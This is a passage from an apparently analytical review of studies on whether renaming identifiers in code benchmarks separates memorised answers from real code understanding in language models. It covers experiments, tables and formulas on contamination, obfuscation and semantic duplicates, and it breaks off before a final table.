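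Across all languages and lengths, StarCoder's accuracy was 24.67 percentage points lower on the rewritten files. The team ran 600 tasks for this comparison and 120 more on Python and Go files with randomly chosen changes, 720 in all. The results for those two languages, in per cent, were:

| Version of the code | Python: 1, 3, 5 lines | Go: 1, 3, 5 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80, 45, 25 | 65, 40, 35 |
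| Random changes | 60, 30, 20 | 60, 25, 25 |
| Changes chosen to reduce similarity | 35, 20, 15 | 35, 20, 5 |

Each figure comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points. But the drops are large, and the leak is certain. The single-line results, which include a 45-point drop for Python, are especially suggestive because a model given nearly all of a familiar file has the best chance of recalling the missing line.

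The study does not report how much of this was due to renaming, and it has no version of the files in which only the names were changed. In a preliminary trial, the team applied each of the 26 changes separately to one Python file and one Go file, and StarCoder still completed 94.3% of the 52 resulting files correctly. Only four of those files had renamed functions or variables, and none had both, so the trial can't show what renaming all the identifiers in a class would do.

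The team also concludes that similarity to the original is a good indicator of how far the rewriting has removed the effect of a leak. The method for choosing changes was meant to reduce similarity, and it did produce lower accuracy than random choice. It sorts the changes into six categories and picks category i with probability

P(i) = exp(g(i)/T) / Σ exp(g(j)/T)

where g(i) is the drop in similarity that the category last achieved and T is a setting that controls randomness. The team set T to 2, which makes the choice almost random. If one category had just lowered similarity by 0.3 and the other five by nothing, its probability would be 19%, compared with 17% under an even choice. The separate rule that rejects any change which raises similarity probably matters more.

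Heavily rewritten code is often convoluted, and that, rather than lost memory, could explain why similarity and accuracy fall together. Some changes made completion easier, however. When the tool moved a complicated condition into its own function, StarCoder only had to call that function instead of reconstructing the condition, so a few completions succeeded in the rewritten file after failing in the original.

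### Names in more recent studies

The following studies from 2026 confirm that names still affect models, though none repeats the ClassEval-Obf experiment. Inoue (2026), in *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, hid the names in pairs of differently written programs and asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the two programs did the same thing. The names made a significant difference to the models' answers.

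Names can also mislead. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognise known algorithms, such as bubble sort, in source code. Without informative names, the share of real implementations that the models found fell by 4–5 percentage points, but a larger share of the ones they reported were correct. This may be because they no longer assumed that any method called `sort` was a bubble sort. The lower recall can be explained without memorisation, because a name that states the algorithm gives the answer away even if the model has never seen the program.

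People also lose some accuracy when code is renamed. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, participants predicted 40.46% of outputs correctly when the code was unaltered. Renaming the variables lowered their accuracy by 1.78 points, using misleading names lowered it by 2.44, and scrambling the order of execution lowered it by 6.31. Most of the functions were called `myFunct` even in the unaltered code, so the experiment left out the effect of the function's name, which is the most informative one. The losses from renaming are smaller than most of the models' losses, but the two experiments used different programs.

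Two benchmark studies support a broader version of Le and colleagues' suspicion, namely that models can answer correctly without following the code. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that models rely heavily on pattern-matching shortcuts to solve existing tests of code understanding. *CoRE* (2026) found that the scores of eight leading models varied significantly between equivalent versions of the same program, and that models sometimes gave the right final output after getting the intermediate values wrong. In those cases, a model could have recalled a memorised output or made a good guess based on similar programs. Asking for intermediate values on renamed classes would at least show where a model loses track of the code.

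## Does a lower score show lost memory or lost information?

Le and colleagues interpret a lower score on a renamed class mainly as a sign that the model can no longer rely on code it memorized. The main objection is that names also carry information, so renaming should lower scores even on code that no model has trained on. A lower score alone would then be weak evidence of leakage.

The objection is strongest when a model has to write code. Suppose an unpublished vending machine class contains an empty method with the description "complete the sale". With the original names, a programmer can tell that the method should subtract `price` from `balance`. With placeholders, the description doesn't show whether to subtract `var3` from `var4` or the reverse. Even an expert would do worse on the renamed task, because renaming removed part of the specification. In output prediction, good names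 can make the work easier, but they aren't needed to find the answer.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* when they removed information from names in stages. Models generally understood code less well as the names became less informative or misleading, and their answers often followed the false meaning of misleading names. The effect was smaller in type inference, when a model could work out the type from nearby code.

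Human readers offer a rough check, because they are unlikely to have memorised the outputs of test programs. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, 50 computer science students predicted the outputs of short functions. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) breaks down the results by experience. With uninformative names, beginners' accuracy fell from 34.2% to 26.7%, while the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40.5% to 44.0%. The beginners' percentages represent only 13 correct answers out of 38 and 8 out of 30, so the difference could easily be chance, although it makes sense that names matter most to readers who struggle to follow the code.

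Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the same 20 functions to seven small models. The best, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The functions come from a multilingual edition of HumanEval, so the model may well have trained on them, yet its score did not fall when uninformative names replaced the originals. Only the misleading names lowered it, which is another reason not to use them to measure leakage.

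### Subtracting the fall on unseen code

To find out how much of a fall comes from lost memory, a tester can measure what renaming costs on code the model can't remember, and subtract it:

effect of lost memory = (fall on seen code) − (fall on unseen code)

Suppose a model gets these scores:

| Classes | Original names | New names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
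| Unseen | 60% | 53% | 7 points |

The effect of lost memory is 12 − 7 = 5 points. Without the unseen classes, a tester might have attributed all 12 points to leakage. The model's advantage on seen classes shrinks by the same 5 points, from 20 to 15. The remaining 15 points could mean that the seen classes are easier or that the model still recalls them under their new names, and a tester can't determine which from this calculation.

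The subtraction relies on several assumptions:

- The unseen code is really unseen, including older versions and copies of it.
- The names in both groups are equally informative, and the tasks depend on them equally.
- The cost of new names is the same number of points in both groups. If it is the same share of the score instead, the unseen classes lost 7/60, or 11.7%. The seen classes would lose 9.3 points for the same reason, which leaves only 2.7 for memory.
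- If the tester compares two models on the same code, both models cope equally well with new names.

It also needs a lot of data, because the noise in both falls adds up. Suppose each group has 100 classes, as many as ClassEval has. Among the seen classes, renaming turns 16 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. Among the unseen classes, the numbers are 11 and 4. These changes produce the falls of 12 and 7 points in the table, but the 5-point difference between them has a standard error of about 5.7 points. The tester would need over 500 classes in each group for a 5-point difference to reach twice its standard error.

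### A leak planted on purpose

Bisharat and colleagues ran this control on their TLA+ tasks, in which a model writes a formal specification of a system from a description. They split 111 tasks at random into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half plus 292 shared tasks, with three passes over the data. For each of the 111 tasks, one copy had trained on it and the other had not, so the seen and unseen tasks were equally difficult by design. They repeated the procedure with Gemma 4 31B.

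They graded the answers by behaviour. A specification passed if it allowed the same behaviour as the reference, whatever names it used. On the 90 tasks that this grader could handle, scores fell by the following numbers of percentage points (with 95% intervals for the difference):

| Model | Fall on seen tasks | Fall on unseen tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
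| Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

Qwen's score fell about 60% as much on unseen tasks as on seen ones. A tester who renamed only the seen tasks would have overestimated the effect of lost memory by a factor of two and a half. The two estimates of that effect are similar and positive, but both intervals include zero.

Random names take more tokens to write, so more answers reached the length limit after renaming. This does not explain the drop in score on unseen tasks, because the drop was larger, at 9.8 points for Qwen, on the 43 tasks where no answer reached the limit.

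Memory probably plays little part in the fall on unseen tasks, because the open models tested earlier on this kind of task had solved at most 1% of them. Bisharat and colleagues say it plays no part, which is a little too strong, since the specifications come from public GitHub repositories and both models may have been trained on them before fine-tuning. The planted leak was also unusually strong, because the models were trained on each specification together with its test description. When the team fine-tuned models on the specification files alone, training had no measurable effect on correctness.

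The study also found that the grading method can lower scores after renaming. The benchmark's usual grading requires exact names, including those that the descriptions omit and that a model can't guess after renaming. Under this grading, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28.3% to 18.2%. On the 90 tasks graded both with and without the name requirement, Opus 4.8 lost 10.4 points when names counted and 3.1 when only behaviour did. GPT-5 lost 2.4 points with the requirement and none without it. For these two models, then, most of the drop that looked like lost memory came from the grading.

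### ObfusEval

Another way to apply the control is to compare models trained on different data. *Unseen Horizons* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison possible with ObfusEval, a benchmark of 1,354 functions from five open-source C projects, including the widely used database Redis. C has no classes, but most of the functions depend on other parts of their project.

All the functions come from changes the projects accepted between May and December 2023. GPT-4-1106's training data ended in April 2023, so it did not include these versions. The training data of GPT-4-0125, a slightly later release, may include some of them. The models wrote functions from a description (generation) or from a description and part of the code (completion). A function counted as solved if at least one of five attempts passed the project's tests.

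The new names kept most of the information in the old ones. For example, `addReplyNull` became `appendResponseNull`, and `client` became `ClientInfo`. Lost information should therefore be less of a problem here than with placeholders. But the team also reworded the descriptions, so the drops in score can't be attributed to renaming alone.

The published averages give every project equal weight, so the 78 functions from libgit2 count as much as the 681 from Redis. Weighting each project by its number of functions gives these scores, in per cent:

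| Model | Seen the code? | Generation | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-1106 | No | 15.2 → 12.6 | 11.1 → 13.8 |
| GPT-4-1106 | No | 20.7 → 18.2 | 25.0 → 16.4 |
| GPT-4-0125 | Possibly | 24.1 → 19.5 | 21.6 → 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Possibly | 17.1 → 17.2 | 25.3 → 9.8 |

Weighting makes renaming look much less damaging. The published averages for generation imply that scores fell by a quarter, but the weighted ones fell by an eighth. (The 62.5% fall that the paper highlights combines renaming with changes to the structure of the code.)

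For generation, the two versions of GPT-4 give the result that supporters of renaming would expect:

(24.1 − 19.5) − (20.7 − 18.2) = 2.1 points

For completion, the order reverses:

(21.6 − 19.1) − (25.0 − 16.4) = −6.1 points

A negative effect of lost memory makes no sense, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong or the data must be too noisy. Adding the other two models doesn't help. The average fall in score for the two models that may have seen the code, minus the average for the two that had not, is −0.3 points for generation and +6.0 for completion, and both have the opposite sign to the estimates without the added models.

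Much of the reversal between the two versions of GPT-4 comes from one project, Redis, which supplies half of the functions. In completion, GPT-4-1106 lost 11.2 points on the Redis functions, while GPT-4-0125 gained half a point. On the other four projects together, GPT-4-1106 lost 6.0 points and GPT-4-0125 lost 5.5.

The comparison also assumes that GPT-4-1106 had no memory of the code, which is doubtful. Zhang, Xie and colleagues included functions that the projects had modified as well as new ones. Redis had been public for years by 2023, so GPT-4-1106 had probably trained on earlier versions of many of these functions and on most of the names they use. If so, part of the drop in its score may reflect lost memory, and subtracting that drop removes some of the effect that the comparison is supposed to measure.

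In ObfusEval, renaming lowered six of the eight weighted scores, but the study can't separate the effects of lost memory and lost information. To do so, it would need to test the same model on both old code and code from new projects.

### Recall in SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues came closer to that design in September 2026 with SchrodingerRepo, which disguises whole software projects. They first tested whether models could recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified without access to the projects.

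Experts divided each issue into pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. The first prompt gave the model only the task's ID and a few of these pieces. The experts checked each answer for details of the task that the prompt had not revealed, then either revealed more of the issue or asked for more concrete evidence. They sorted the results into four levels: no recall, recall of the affected files or functions, recall of the repair's logic, and recall of actual lines of the repair or details of its tests.

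Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled actual lines or test details. The 65% probably overestimates how many tasks were memorised, because a model familiar with a project can often guess which file an issue concerns. The 18% is harder to explain by guessing, although a simple bug may have only one obvious fix. The team doesn't report running the same procedure on issues newer than the models, which would have shown how often experts mistake a good guess for recall.

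### Disguising the projects

SchrodingerRepo rewords the issue, renames the project's own identifiers, files and folders, reorders the definitions within files, and rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does. A random seed determines the new names, so the same seed always produces the same names. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes | Extra actions with new names |
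|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, or 30 to 37 of the 500 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance. No other single change lowered a score by more than 3.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference for two of the models and lowered the third model's score by 2.0 points.

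A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, had the largest fall under all four changes, from 56.7% to 42.3%. The team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so the result fits the memory explanation. But comparing it with the other models is not fair, because both the model and the set of tasks differ. It would be better to compare the same model's falls on tasks it recalled and tasks it did not. The recall test would make this possible, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

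The new names are ordinary words, and some also suggest the wrong purpose for the code they name. An agent that needs to change how Django, a web framework, builds database queries has good reason to open a file that defines `QuerySet`, but much less reason to open one that defines `LedgerSuite`. Neutral names would have removed the clue in `QuerySet` without adding a false one.

### How agents spend the extra effort

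With all four changes in place, the agents used more than 80% of their additional actions to move around the project, search, read files and run small experiments, and few to edit or test. Apparently, they had more trouble locating the bug than fixing it.

This happened in one Django task. Django gives each field with a fixed list of choices a method that returns a readable label, and the bug was that this method overwrote the user's own version. In the original project, the agent searched the folder `django/db/models` for the word "display" and soon found the code. In the disguised project, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models`, and the method's name contained "label" instead of "display". The agent listed directories, searched the source and test files and built a small reproduction of the bug before it was sure. It took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same repair.

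This example fits either explanation. The agent may have remembered where Django keeps this code, or it may have worked it out from informative names, as a programmer new to Django could. Even if it relied on memory, knowing how Django is organised is different from having memorised the repair. A developer using an agent to work on Django would want it to know how the code is organised.

Agents can also make up for some of what renaming removes by exploring the code. On SWE-QA, a set of questions about software projects, new names lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only half a point, but it took 41% more actions, compared with 18% more for GPT-5.4-mini. A pass rate or an average score can therefore understate the effect of new names if the agent can keep exploring.

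### The control with newer tasks

To test whether the four changes simply make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks come from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of similar problems.

| Tasks | Original | All four changes | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 → 19.8 |
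| Newer tasks (110) | 17.27% | 17.27% | 15.8 → 17.1 |

The score on newer tasks did not change, so under the formula the whole 11.2-point fall on SWE-bench Verified is due to lost familiarity. The team concludes that disguising a project does not make its tasks inherently harder.

The pass rates only weakly support that conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 newer tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified, it lost 24% of its original score. If new names and the other changes lowered the score by the same share on any project, remembered or not, the model would have solved four or five fewer of the newer tasks.

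Chance could hide a loss that small, because agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose the changes tend to make an agent fail seven tasks it had solved and solve two or three it had failed. The expected loss is then four or five tasks, but the number of solved tasks would stay level or rise about one time in ten. Averaging over several runs would reduce this risk, but it can't make up for having so few solved tasks.

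The newer tasks that the model could solve may also have been unusual. It solved 17% of the newer tasks, presumably the easiest ones, and an easy issue often contains an error message that leads straight to the faulty line. An agent with such a message has little need for informative names.

The number of actions is better evidence because it comes from all 110 tasks, not just the 19 successes. GPT-5.4-mini took fewer actions on the original SWE-bench projects than on the newer ones, which suggests it had already learned how their code is organized. Renaming added about 8.6 actions per task on SWE-bench Verified and only 1.3 on the newer tasks. If the new names were equally confusing everywhere, the two increases should have been closer. Chen and colleagues also report that effort rose more in older, widely used projects, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

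GPT-5.4-mini therefore probably benefited from familiarity with the SWE-bench projects. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the original names, because the team did not test renaming alone on the newer tasks. The team also ran this control on only one model.

### Names that are hard to process

New names can lower a score without removing any information, because models read code as tokens and an unusual name may split into awkward pieces. *TokDrift* (2025) tested this by changing only the naming style, which keeps the words in a name but can change its tokens. For example, Llama 3 splits `_sortedLst` into the three tokens `_sorted`, `L` and `st`, but when an underscore separates the words, `_lst` is a single token.

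The study's measure of sensitivity to such changes was 6.58 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model when the pieces of the names stayed the same, and 10.57 when at least one name split differently. Larger Qwen models were no less sensitive to changes in naming style than smaller ones. Some of this sensitivity could come from memory, since a new split breaks up text that the model may have memorised. But some of it very likely occurs on unseen code too.

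Names that look alike can lower scores far more. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) reports a test in which models judged whether statements about the results of short Java programs were true. On programs from HumanEval-X, the multilingual edition of HumanEval, renaming identifiers to strings such as `m_00lI1` lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.5% to 40.2%. Adding useless code or rearranging the order of execution lowered it by at most six points.

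An accuracy of 40.2% is too low for lost memory to be the whole explanation, because a model that always gave the more common of two possible answers would get at least 50%. Something else must also have gone wrong. One possibility is answers in an unusable format, which Rong and colleagues found to be more common among the failures. On their other benchmark, the same kind of renaming lowered the score by only 8.6 points.

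### Redirecting a model's attention

Rong and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy without restoring the names, using a method called CodeSteer. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token influences the result. CodeSteer shifts these weights towards the parts of the program that matter for the answer.

It first analyses the program to find the statements that both depend on the input and affect the output. It gives each token k a relevance p(k) on this basis, and then changes the original weight A(k) to

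new weight = A(k) × (p(k) + ε)^β / Σ A(j) × (p(j) + ε)^β

where β sets the strength of the change, ε is a tiny constant and the sum runs over all the tokens. If two tokens have equal weights of 0.5 but relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, then with β = 1 their new weights are about 0.8 and 0.2. CodeSteer does this only in some of the model's later layers, and it doesn't retrain the model.

For Qwen2.5-7B and renamed programs, the results in per cent were:

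| Benchmark | Original | Renamed | Renamed, with CodeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 76.5 | 40.2 | 78.3 |
| CruxEval-X | 83.1 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

This supports the objection, because CodeSteer does not supply the original names or anything else that could cue a memorised answer. If the model had been relying on such answers, directing it to the relevant statements should not have restored its accuracy so easily. More likely, it could work out the answers from the code but had trouble following the code under the new names.

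However, Rong and colleagues did not run CodeSteer on the original programs. If CodeSteer had raised the original HumanEval-X score to 90%, the score on the renamed programs would still be almost 12 points lower, and some of that difference could be lost memory. They also argue that leakage is unlikely because the models came out before the benchmarks, but HumanEval came out in 2021 and Qwen2.5 in 2024.

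The examples also show why memory and information are hard to separate. One program computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. When the method was called `binomialCoefficient`, the model recognised the formula and answered 3 without following the loop. After heavier changes that included a new name, it traced the loop step by step and also got 3. In a sample of correct answers, the share with no reasoning fell from 16.1% with the original code to 2.7% after renaming.

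A method name such as `binomialCoefficient` helps the model recall general mathematics, not the test program, and it would help in the same way in a class the model had never seen. Comparing the score drop on seen code with the drop on unseen code corrects for this, because renaming removes the benefit from both groups and the loss cancels out when one drop is subtracted from the other.

### When renaming costs almost nothing

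Some models do almost as well on altered code as on the original. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, had seven models translate HumanEval programs from four other languages into Python. They altered the programs in five ways, such as replacing names with placeholders or random names and adding code that never runs. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models. For the last column, each model first tried to restore the program to a readable form.

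| Model | Original | Altered | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |

(The discussion in the paper describes Qwen3-Coder-30B as about three points worse on altered code, but according to the results it was 2.2 points better.)

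These averages include changes other than renaming, but the Java figures are broken down by type of name. Average accuracy across all seven models was 54.1% with the original names, 58.2% with placeholders and 56.6% with random names. Translation is a favourable case because the model is given a complete program and can carry the new names over unchanged. Still, the result shows that removing informative names does not always lower a score.

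The HumanEval result is also hard to reconcile with the memory explanation. HumanEval is among the most widely copied benchmarks, so most of these models had probably seen its problems. If they needed memorised solutions and renaming made those unavailable, their scores should have fallen. Either the models could translate the programs without relying on memory, or they still recognised them after the renaming.

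Restoring the programs lowered accuracy for six of the seven models. This doesn't mean that good names are useless, because the restored names were the models' own guesses and the models sometimes introduced bugs, in one case by ending a loop over an array one step too early. After restoration, GPT-4.1 correctly translated 69.8% of the programs that it had translated correctly in their original form but not in their altered form. One was a binary search whose variables `low`, `high` and `mid` had become `a`, `b` and `c`. But GPT-4.1 might have translated some of these programs correctly on a second attempt without restoration, and Wen and colleagues did not test that.

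The control has to compare the drops on seen and unseen code in the same model, or in two copies of it as in the TLA+ experiment, because models differ in how much they lose on altered code. On altered versions of the same programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 12.2 points and GPT-4.1 lost 2.9. A tester who measured the effect of new names on one model and subtracted it from another model's drop could be wrong by nine points, which is more than any of the models lost to renaming on SWE-bench Verified.

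## What a model can still recall after renaming

The other main objection is that renaming removes too little. It changes the names in a program but leaves the control flow, constants, library calls, error messages and the task itself unchanged. A model trained on the original may recognise it from these and still recall the answer. In that case, even a score that fell after renaming could be inflated.

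### The clues that stay

The following class has placeholder names throughout:

```python
import hashlib, os

class class1:
    def __init__(self):
        self.var1 = {}

    def method1(self, var2, var3):
        if var2 in self.var1:
            raise ValueError("Username already taken")
        var4 = os.urandom(16)
        var5 = hashlib.scrypt(var3.encode(), salt=var4, n=16384, r=8, p=1)
        self.var1[var2] = (var4, var5)

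    def method2(self, var6, var7):
        if var6 not in self.var1:
            return False
        var8, var9 = self.var1[var6]
        return hashlib.scrypt(var7.encode(), salt=var8, n=16384, r=8, p=1) == var9
```

The error message shows that `var2` is a username. The library function `scrypt` turns a password into a code that is hard to reverse, and the salt is random data that makes each code different. So `method1` registers a user and `method2` checks a login. Deleting the message would hide little, because few programs other than login systems store a salted code in one method and compare it in another. The constants 16384, 8 and 1 are also a common setting for `scrypt`.

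Any experienced programmer could recognise a login class, so recognising one is not a sign of leakage. Leakage is a problem if the model has memorised a particular login class and can continue it from memory. If `method2` were blank and the task description were "return True if the password matches", the description and the surrounding code would point to the same solution whatever names the identifiers had. CodeCleaner's structural operators could swap branches or convert loops, but, like renaming, they would leave the message, the library calls and the constants in place.

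These clues are not always enough for a model to recall the original program. Le and colleagues found that models gave old outputs less often after renaming, even though the programs kept their structure. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a model can still recall.

### Fidelity and contamination resistance

The cleanest experiment compares the same model before and after a leak. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 ways of altering test questions in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*. They started with 14 models and dropped those that any of three detection methods flagged as already contaminated, leaving ten with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They then trained each model on the original test questions, in a mild version with one pass over the questions mixed with 20,000 other examples, and in an intensive version with three passes over the questions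 alone.

Let R(M, D) be the list of results that the clean model M gets on the original benchmark D, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Let D′ be the altered benchmark, M* the contaminated model, and H(x, y) the share of positions at which two lists differ. Then

fidelity = 1 − H( R(M, D), R(M, D′) )

contamination resistance = 1 − H( R(M, D′), R(M*, D′) )

Fidelity is high if the clean model gets the same questions right and wrong after the alteration as before. Resistance is high if training on the original questions makes no difference to the results on the altered ones. If altering a ten-question benchmark turns one of the clean model's right answers into a wrong one, fidelity is 0.9. If the contaminated model then solves three altered questions that the clean model failed, resistance is 0.7.

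Both measures compare individual questions because a model can get the same total score before and after an alteration while solving very different questions. For example, it might solve questions 1 and 2 before the alteration and questions 4 and 5 after it.

Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity, and replacing it with unrelated questions gives high resistance. The results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show the trade-off:

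| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that ask for analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

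Replacing words with synonyms hardly reduced the effect of the leak. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the intensive leak changed 31% of results without synonyms and 32% with them. Combining six changes helped more on some benchmarks, but it also changed which questions a clean model could answer.

None of the 16 strategies that keep a question's meaning was significantly more resistant than making no change on every benchmark where it applied. None of the 20 strategies combined high fidelity with high resistance overall. Translation into Chinese appeared to be an exception on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, where it scored about 0.96 on both measures. This is probably because the clean models could answer very few of the original questions, so there were few correct answers for translation to change.

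### How far this applies to code

Sun and colleagues used MMLU, TruthfulQA, RepliQA, and school science and mathematics questions, but no code. Of their strategies, synonym replacement is the closest to renaming, but renaming identifiers throughout a class changes a much larger share of the text. Recalling the right option in a multiple-choice test also takes less memorization than writing a method body. Renaming could therefore hinder recall more than synonym replacement did in these experiments.

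Renaming is also easier to check for correctness than rewording a question, because a tester can run the renamed class to see whether it still does the same thing. One of the combined strategies turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

But correct renaming can have low fidelity. In the earlier example of 100 unseen classes, renaming turned 11 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. That gives a fidelity of 0.85, although every renamed class behaves like the original. Code benchmarks also often score a single sampled attempt, so fidelity would fall below 1 even if a model were run twice on the same test.

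Guan, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on code in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025). They altered programs for output prediction and for translation between languages. Some alterations renamed variables, either to `var1`, `var2` and so on or to random strings. Others rewrote constants as sums, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or added conditions that are always true. When they fine-tuned a model on an original benchmark, the altered versions were "moderately affected", which they take as a sign that these remain useful. The effect also means that some of what the model learned from the original programs carried over to the altered ones.

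In the TLA+ experiment with a planted leak, renaming alone similarly reduced the advantage of having seen a task only slightly, if at all.

*RustMizan* (2026) found a stronger effect. Its benchmark contains 42 real security flaws in Rust programs, each in up to six versions. Open models fine-tuned on the originals did much better on them, but their scores dropped significantly on altered copies. The alterations included new names, new formatting and rewritten loops, so renaming may account for only part of the drop. Because the benchmark has so few flaws, the models may also have tied their answers closely to the exact text, which would make their recall unusually easy to disrupt.

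The same study also tested four leading models without planting a leak. Their overall scores showed no sign of contamination when the code was altered, but one model recalled the flaws' official catalogue numbers in the logs, so a model can evidently recognise a test item even when its score doesn't reveal this.

*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) measures the effect of leakage on code models by comparing leaked test items with altered copies, which it treats as unseen and equally difficult. This comparison underestimates the effect if a model still benefits from the leak on the altered copies, and overestimates it if the alterations make the code harder to follow. The two errors may not cancel out.

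### Training data that matches only in meaning

Renaming helps least when the training data never contained the benchmark's names. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such cases in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its full corpus. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the earlier data, about 260 GB in total.

They first used a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the embeddings of test items and training texts:

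cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ² )

where a and b are the two lists. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. For each test item, the team took up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that the first model had flagged.

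Every MBPP problem and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, had at least one semantic duplicate. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

"At least one" is a generous criterion with so many candidates. On pairs the team had checked by hand, the first model wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time. This hardly matters for MBPP, because about 40% of the close matches the team sampled were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. The CodeForces figure depends more on the second check, and a safer figure is the 28% of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

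The team tried several standard filters on these duplicates, including one that looks for 50-character matches and one designed to catch copied code even if someone has changed the names. Together, the filters removed only 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. *TRACER* (2026), which presents another detection method, explains that comparing code can miss a strong overlap between tasks because one task can have several correct solutions with little syntax in common.

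In the nested list example, the recursive function in the training data used none of the names in the MBPP solution, so changing those names can't remove a cue that the model relied on.

### What semantic duplicates do to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material related to half of a set of MBPP problems and then tested it on both halves. They also tested it on HumanEval, to see whether any gain extended to another benchmark. The scores are in per cent, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points:

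| Training material | Half used in training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

After training on exact copies, the model did 14.2 points better on the half it had seen than on the other half. After training on semantic duplicates, the difference was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Exact copies seem to have taught the model particular answers, while the duplicates seem to have taught it something it could use on any problem of this kind.

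These results partly support renaming, because most of the advantage on particular items disappeared when the training text differed from the test text. But the duplicates differed in much more than names, and the team did not test renamed copies, which are far closer to the originals.

Renaming is unlikely to remove the gain from semantic duplicates, which raised the score on unseen MBPP problems by 7.2 points and on HumanEval by 11.7. It's debatable whether to call this inflation. If a model has learned to flatten lists and count characters from thousands of similar exercises, it can do those things, and a person who learned the same way would get credit for it. The score is misleading only if readers take it as evidence about less familiar problems.

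The gain looked narrower on MuSR, the reasoning benchmark without code. For each item in one half of the benchmark, the team added four semantic duplicates to 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP in real data. After ten passes, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates. Olmo 3 did not improve on another set of detective puzzles, though it scored close to chance on those anyway.

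### Guessing the original names

A model may be able to undo some of the renaming by working out suitable names from the code. Queyrut and colleagues tested this on methods from their 51 renamed Java projects. They told each model which names the tools had replaced and asked for the originals.

One method, renamed to `g`, gets a file and checks that it is readable and not a directory. Qwen restored three of the method's five names exactly, including `isReadable` for the method itself. For the other two, it chose reasonable alternatives: `getResource` instead of `getURL` and `logger` instead of `log`.

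Exact recovery was much rarer overall. The table gives the average share of names that each model restored exactly:

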